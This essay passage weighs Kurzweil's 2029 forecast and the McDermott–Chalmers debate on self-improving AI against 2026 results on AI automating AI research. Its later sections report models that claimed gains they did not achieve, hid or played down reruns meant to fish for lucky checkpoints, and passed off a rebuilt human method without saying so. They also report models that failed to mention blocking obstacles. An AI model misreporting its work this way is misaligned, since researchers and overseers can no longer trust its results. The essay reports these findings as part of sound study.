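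Kurzweil wins if a computer passes before the end of 2029, and otherwise Kapor wins. Kurzweil or a committee member can call a session early if they raise the money, and the rules provide for a final one in 2029. On the forecasting site Metaculus, Barnett asked for the probability that Kurzweil wins (*Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, 2020), and 525 forecasters put it at 85%. The same page gives a related forecast for a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test. Its central date is May 2029, which is in Kurzweil's year, and its range runs from November 2026 to October 2033. Goertzel had wanted forecasts in this form.

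### Abilities beyond conversation

Kurzweil now states his prediction in wider terms. In June 2024 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, wrote that Kurzweil seemed to have moved his date to perhaps 2032. Kurzweil emailed a correction, which Marcus (2024) printed in *clarification from ray kurzweil*. Kurzweil still expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2029, which he defined as AI that can perform "any cognitive task an educated human can". He added that matching the best human poets was a higher standard and might take longer. He describes his definition of AGI as his old one, but a machine could pass a test of text conversation and still fail at many cognitive tasks.

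AI has far surpassed the educated human in mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, then withdrew three of them over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). In December another OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026). The conjecture was that any space matching the four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly. A computer has checked the proof of the main result.

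Software has seen comparable gains. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Experts once needed 20 person-years to verify a single operating system kernel.

But "any cognitive task" is a demanding standard, because machines fail it if there is even one ordinary task they can't do. Some of the remaining gaps are in things an employer would expect of any office assistant, such as mentioning that a missing file has blocked the work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that in two tests the new models failed more often than their predecessor to mention such obstacles.

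Speech was another weak point, at least for slightly older systems. In the spoken Turing test reported in *Human or Machine?* (2026), listeners judged the best system to be human about 38% of the time in English, compared with 87% for real speakers. The bet uses text, so this weakness won't affect it.

Predictions for the coming year also show gaps in current AI's abilities. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Many teenagers can already learn an unfamiliar game in an afternoon. Daniel Kokotajlo, the other guest, says current systems use data inefficiently, though he expects this limitation to disappear quickly.

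### What forecasters expect now

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a provisional 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Legg's term means, roughly, a system that can do the cognitive things people can typically do. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Someone could consistently accept both forecasts, because a machine could match a typical person at thinking years before machines took over every job, particularly manual ones.

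Kurzweil's definition of human-level AI is closer to Legg's than to Erdil's. If Legg is about right, Kurzweil's date is more likely than not to hold, with a year or two to spare. Legg works for a company that is trying to build human-level AI, which is a reason for some caution, but so does Erdil. A forecast of 2029 was eccentric in 2006 but is now well within the range of informed opinion.

In September 2026 the Hungarian news site ma.hu reported in *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* that Kurzweil was standing by his decades-old forecast for around 2029. Two months later, in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), he talked about people merging with AI but gave no date. He said that putting language and purpose inside a machine has "already been done".

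The widest disagreement is over what comes after human-level AI. Patel reports that Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. They differ mainly over how much AI can speed up AI research with a fixed supply of computing power.

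## The objection that self-improving AI assumes what it must show

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about the part of Kurzweil's story that McDermott found hardest to accept. Kurzweil expects machines to match human intelligence, then redesign themselves and far surpass it, on the way to the Singularity he dates to 2045. McDermott called AI far beyond the human level "super-strong AI" and had two objections to Kurzweil's account of how it would arise. He thought the account was circular, because machines would already have to be past the human level to do the clever work of improving themselves. He also doubted that intelligence has general principles that would support improvement "without limit".

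### What self-improvement can explain

Saying that a machine will improve itself until it is as good as the best AI researchers explains very little, because the machine would already need much of a researcher's skill to do so. If Kurzweil relied on self-improvement to bring AI up to the human level, McDermott's objection would seriously weaken his argument.

But Kurzweil expects people to bring AI up to the human level by scanning and modelling the brain. Self-improvement comes afterwards, and it can start without a machine smarter than people. A machine that matches the full range of human intelligence could do AI research about as well as the people who built it, and its owner could run many copies around the clock. McDermott's requirement for self-improvement is therefore a little too strict, and his objection has little bearing on the 2029 forecast.

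Kurzweil's version still has a gap. He tests for human-level AI with a conversation, which nearly everyone can hold, but very few people can design an AI system. A machine could pass the Turing test in 2029 and be no better at improving itself than most people would be at improving it.

In his 2010 article on the singularity, Chalmers avoids the circle by treating reaching the human level as a separate step. He builds on an argument that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1965. Good reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still.

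Good's argument starts with a machine already above human level. To get there, Chalmers relies on what he calls an extendible method, a way of building AI that people can easily improve. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not obviously extendible, since getting better at conceiving children doesn't make the children more intelligent. Brain emulation has the same weakness, because copying a brain more exactly doesn't make it more intelligent. Machine learning probably is extendible, because engineers can improve the learning procedure or run it for longer. So the training methods that engineers came to use look better suited to passing human level than emulation does, although Chalmers thinks experiments on emulated brains could lead to an extendible method.

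### Minds that build better minds

Goertzel answered McDermott's doubt about general principles by describing a chain of minds, each of which needs to understand only enough about intelligence to build a slightly better one. No mind has to understand intelligence as a whole, and a single theory of it need not exist. This is a good answer to the claim that self-improvement requires such a theory, but it doesn't show that the chain will be long. A mind may understand a great deal about intelligence and still be unable to build a better one.

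Goertzel made a concession on the words "without limit". This does little to weaken Kurzweil's argument, since a machine with limited intelligence could still transform the world if the limit were far above human intelligence. Chalmers accepts that the laws of physics limit intelligence, but he sees little reason to think that humans are near the limit. He argues that it would be surprising if evolution had happened to stop just short of it.

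A more worrying possibility for Kurzweil is that "intelligence" is a loose name for many separate abilities, so a machine could get better at one without getting better at the rest. Chalmers reformulates the argument to allow for this. He needs only one ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, where better programmers can write programs that are better at programming. If other abilities that people care about rise along with it, they will also increase rapidly. But he admits that programming skill might increase rapidly while the ability to solve scientific problems lags behind, and he calls it an open question how strongly such abilities are linked.

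### Gains that shrink and gains that don't

McDermott returned to the subject in 2012, when the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published responses to Chalmers's article. Chalmers counted him among seven wholehearted sceptics, and as one of only three of them who engaged with the argument in detail. After a miscommunication between McDermott and the editors, the journal printed a faulty draft of McDermott (2012), *Response to 'The Singularity' by David Chalmers*, and a corrected version appeared on Yale's website. The quotations here come from Chalmers's reply and may differ from the corrected text.

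McDermott's formal objection was that a series of increases, "each exponentially smaller than the previous one, will reach a limit". If the first machine improves on its makers by 1 unit, the next adds 1/2, the next 1/4 and so on, the total approaches 2 but never passes it. Infinitely many generations can therefore each improve on the last without producing super-strong AI.

Chalmers replied that McDermott had overlooked a definition. Chalmers's article sets a minimum gain, δ (delta), equal to the gap between the first machine above the human level and its maker. A new machine counts as the next in the series only if it beats its maker by at least δ. After *n* generations, the total gain is at least *n* × δ, which passes any limit if *n* is large enough.

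Chalmers also suggests treating δ as a ratio. The table compares a steady 10% gain with his example of diminishing returns, in which a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain and then a 2.5% gain. Each figure is the newest system's intelligence as a multiple of the human designers' intelligence.

| Generations | Gain halves each time | Gain stays at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 1.21 | 1.61 |
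| 10 | 1.21 | 2.59 |
| 49 | 1.21 | 107 |

Chalmers is right on the formal point, but his definition only specifies what would count as the next machine in the series. He needs a separate premise that there will always be one. If gains shrink, some machine will build a successor that falls short of δ, so the series will end and the premise will be false. McDermott's arithmetic is therefore a reason to doubt the premise, though it doesn't prove the argument invalid. Chalmers accepts that a critic can question the premise, but he thinks McDermott's formal point gives no reason to.

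Shrinking gains do not always add up to a limit. If successive generations gain 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total grows without bound, though it takes 12,367 generations to pass 10. McDermott's objection requires gains that shrink by a constant factor, or close to it, while Kurzweil's argument requires gains that shrink slowly, if at all.

Believers in a rapid takeoff have used McDermott's kind of sum for the opposite purpose. Chalmers describes an argument by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky in which AI researchers double their own speed with each generation of hardware. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next six months, and so on. The total never passes four years, so infinitely many generations would fit into that time. Chalmers notes that physics rules this out. The argument still differs from McDermott's in which quantity shrinks. If the time per generation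 shrinks while the gains hold up, there is an explosion, but if the gains shrink fast enough, faster generations only mean that progress reaches its limit sooner.

Chalmers's premise rests on what he calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that a given increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the intelligence of the systems one can design. He supports it by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. The difference between them was modest on the scale from mouse to human, yet Turing could design a computer and the average person could design nothing of importance. This shows that small differences between designers can make large differences to what they design. But Turing's computer was not a better designer than Turing, so the example leaves open whether a designer's advantage would carry over to the systems it designs.

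Chalmers reports that a teacher at one of his talks parodied Good's argument. If we could train a teacher who surpassed all others, that teacher could train better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects one, partly because a teacher who is 10% better does not reliably produce pupils who teach 10% better. Designing AI may differ from teaching, since an engineer can replace the machinery while a teacher has to work with the pupil's brain. Still, the parody shows that Good's form of reasoning does not guarantee its conclusion. Chalmers was disappointed that none of his commentators focused on the proportionality thesis, which he thought might decide the matter.

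McDermott and Chalmers disagreed less than their exchange suggests. McDermott allowed that there could be hundreds of machines above the human level, and said it would be surprising if the least intelligence needed for civilization were also the most that is possible. Chalmers answered that it would be just as surprising if we were close to the maximum. Even if we were, he added, speed and numbers could take machines almost as far. He imagined a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses achieved in five years on the Manhattan Project. That is about 160 million times faster, but the speed-up could apply only to thinking, because the project also had to build factories and wait for them to produce uranium and plutonium.

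### The argument from P≠NP

McDermott also tried to prove that improvement must run out. His theorem, stated informally, is that there are no extendible methods in Chalmers's sense unless P = NP (McDermott 2012).

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in "polynomial time", meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. One example is whether a salesman can visit every city on a list and return home within a given mileage. Adding up the length of one route is easy, but 20 cities allow about 6 × 10¹⁶ round trips. This problem is also NP-complete, meaning that a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, and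 so that P≠NP.

McDermott took an extendible method to be one that produces a series of programs, each able to solve larger instances of an NP-complete problem in polynomial time. Anyone with such a method could solve an instance of any size by running the method until it produced a program that could handle that size, then running that program. If the improvements were quick and not too many were needed, the procedure would take polynomial time, and P would equal NP. So if P≠NP, no method is extendible in this sense.

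Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who worked on the risks of self-improving AI at the Singularity Institute, answered this objection in their chapter "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import". They agreed that P≠NP is probably true but denied that it matters here. An intelligence explosion only requires a program to improve itself until it vastly outperforms people, who cannot solve every large NP-complete problem quickly either. A dispatcher who plans delivery routes needs good routes, not the shortest possible ones. A machine could find better routes than any dispatcher, and do better science than any scientist, while still being subject to the limit McDermott described.

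Muehlhauser, who was on the other side of the argument, later wrote in an online discussion that he had sent this answer to McDermott and that McDermott agreed with it. Muehlhauser also said that the passage did not rebut everything he disagreed with in McDermott's paper. The doubt about whether real methods are extendible enough does not depend on P≠NP. Chalmers thought his argument did not need indefinite extendibility. He relied on extendibility only to get a little past the human level, and expected more intelligent systems to keep inventing new methods after that.

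### How much AI research AI can do

In 2006 McDermott could treat self-improvement as a single clever task that machines either can or cannot do. AI research has turned out to involve many tasks, and machines have been taking them over at different times. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides the work of a leading company into more than sixty tasks and rates how far current AI automates each one on a scale from 0 to 5.

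Automation has gone furthest in programming. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reported in *Automating AI Research* (2026) that most people he met at the leading companies now wrote code entirely through AI systems, and increasingly had them write the tests too. He also cited the research group METR, which measures how long skilled people need for the tasks that AI completes half the time. That length rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in early 2026.

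Some of this work improves AI itself. OpenAI had its model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the low-level code that carries out the model's own arithmetic. This and similar improvements cut the cost of running OpenAI's models for customers by 20%. Sol also handled the later stages of training for a smaller model, Luna, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. The same article quotes Anthropic's June 2026 warning that AI which designs its own successor without human help did not yet exist but "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for".

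OpenAI's internal use of AI agents, measured by the text they process, grew about 22-fold in six months. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Better Call Sol The Workhorse* quotes OpenAI as saying that such figures do not measure research progress on their own. A lot of new code can go into ideas that fail.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, 2026), Owen and Bye tested whether models could come up with a good idea themselves. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to invent a technique for the later stages of training that would beat a strong existing baseline. Each model had 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time and no internet access. For comparison, they used Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced it.

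Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading. It also made training much slower. When Owen and Bye adjusted for this and excluded gains from lucky reruns, the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older techniques. Fable 5's technique failed to improve performance, although the model claimed a gain. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a good score by chance more likely. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model being trained), but its write-up mentioned them only in passing. Sol's write-up omitted its reruns.

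By the time Owen and Bye finished, newer models were available whose training data probably included the paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method, without saying so. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it, gave up after several failed experiments, and presented a change that contributed little as its main novelty. Neither matched the original result. Fable 5 also fell short of it, even when Owen and Bye gave it the paper. So the models had trouble both finding a good idea and carrying it out.

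The test is hard because Owen and Bye compared the models with a human project that had succeeded, and many human researchers with the same budget would also have failed to invent something as good. It also covers only one invention. But other tests had similar results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) describes two case studies in which agents had six days to work on the central question of an unpublished paper. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reported that five models fell short of the target on a set of 25 machine-learning research problems in November.

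Agents do much better when they immediately get a numerical measure of whether a change has worked. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes an agent that tried about 700 changes to a training recipe and kept about 20, which together cut training time by around 11%. In a public contest to train a small language model quickly, one person-made invention, a new method for adjusting the network's weights, had cut the time by 21%. The two figures come from different settings, but they illustrate the difference between many small adjustments and one deeper idea.

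McDermott was right that machines below the human level struggle with the cleverest part of the work, but wrong if he thought this meant they could contribute nothing to their own improvement. Chalmers accepted in 2010 that the process of self-improvement "need not start at the human level", although he doubted that less intelligent systems could sustain it. The self-improvement that exists in 2026 is weaker than the process he had in mind, because people still supply many of the ideas and check the results.

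The human share of the work limits how much this partial feedback can speed up a project. If programming took half of a project's time and AI reduced that to nothing, the project would finish twice as fast. If AI could do nine-tenths of the work instantly, it would finish ten times as fast. Misleading write-ups reduce the speedup further, because someone has to check every claimed result. But even a doubling in speed would bring human-level AI closer, and it would not require a machine that had already reached that level.
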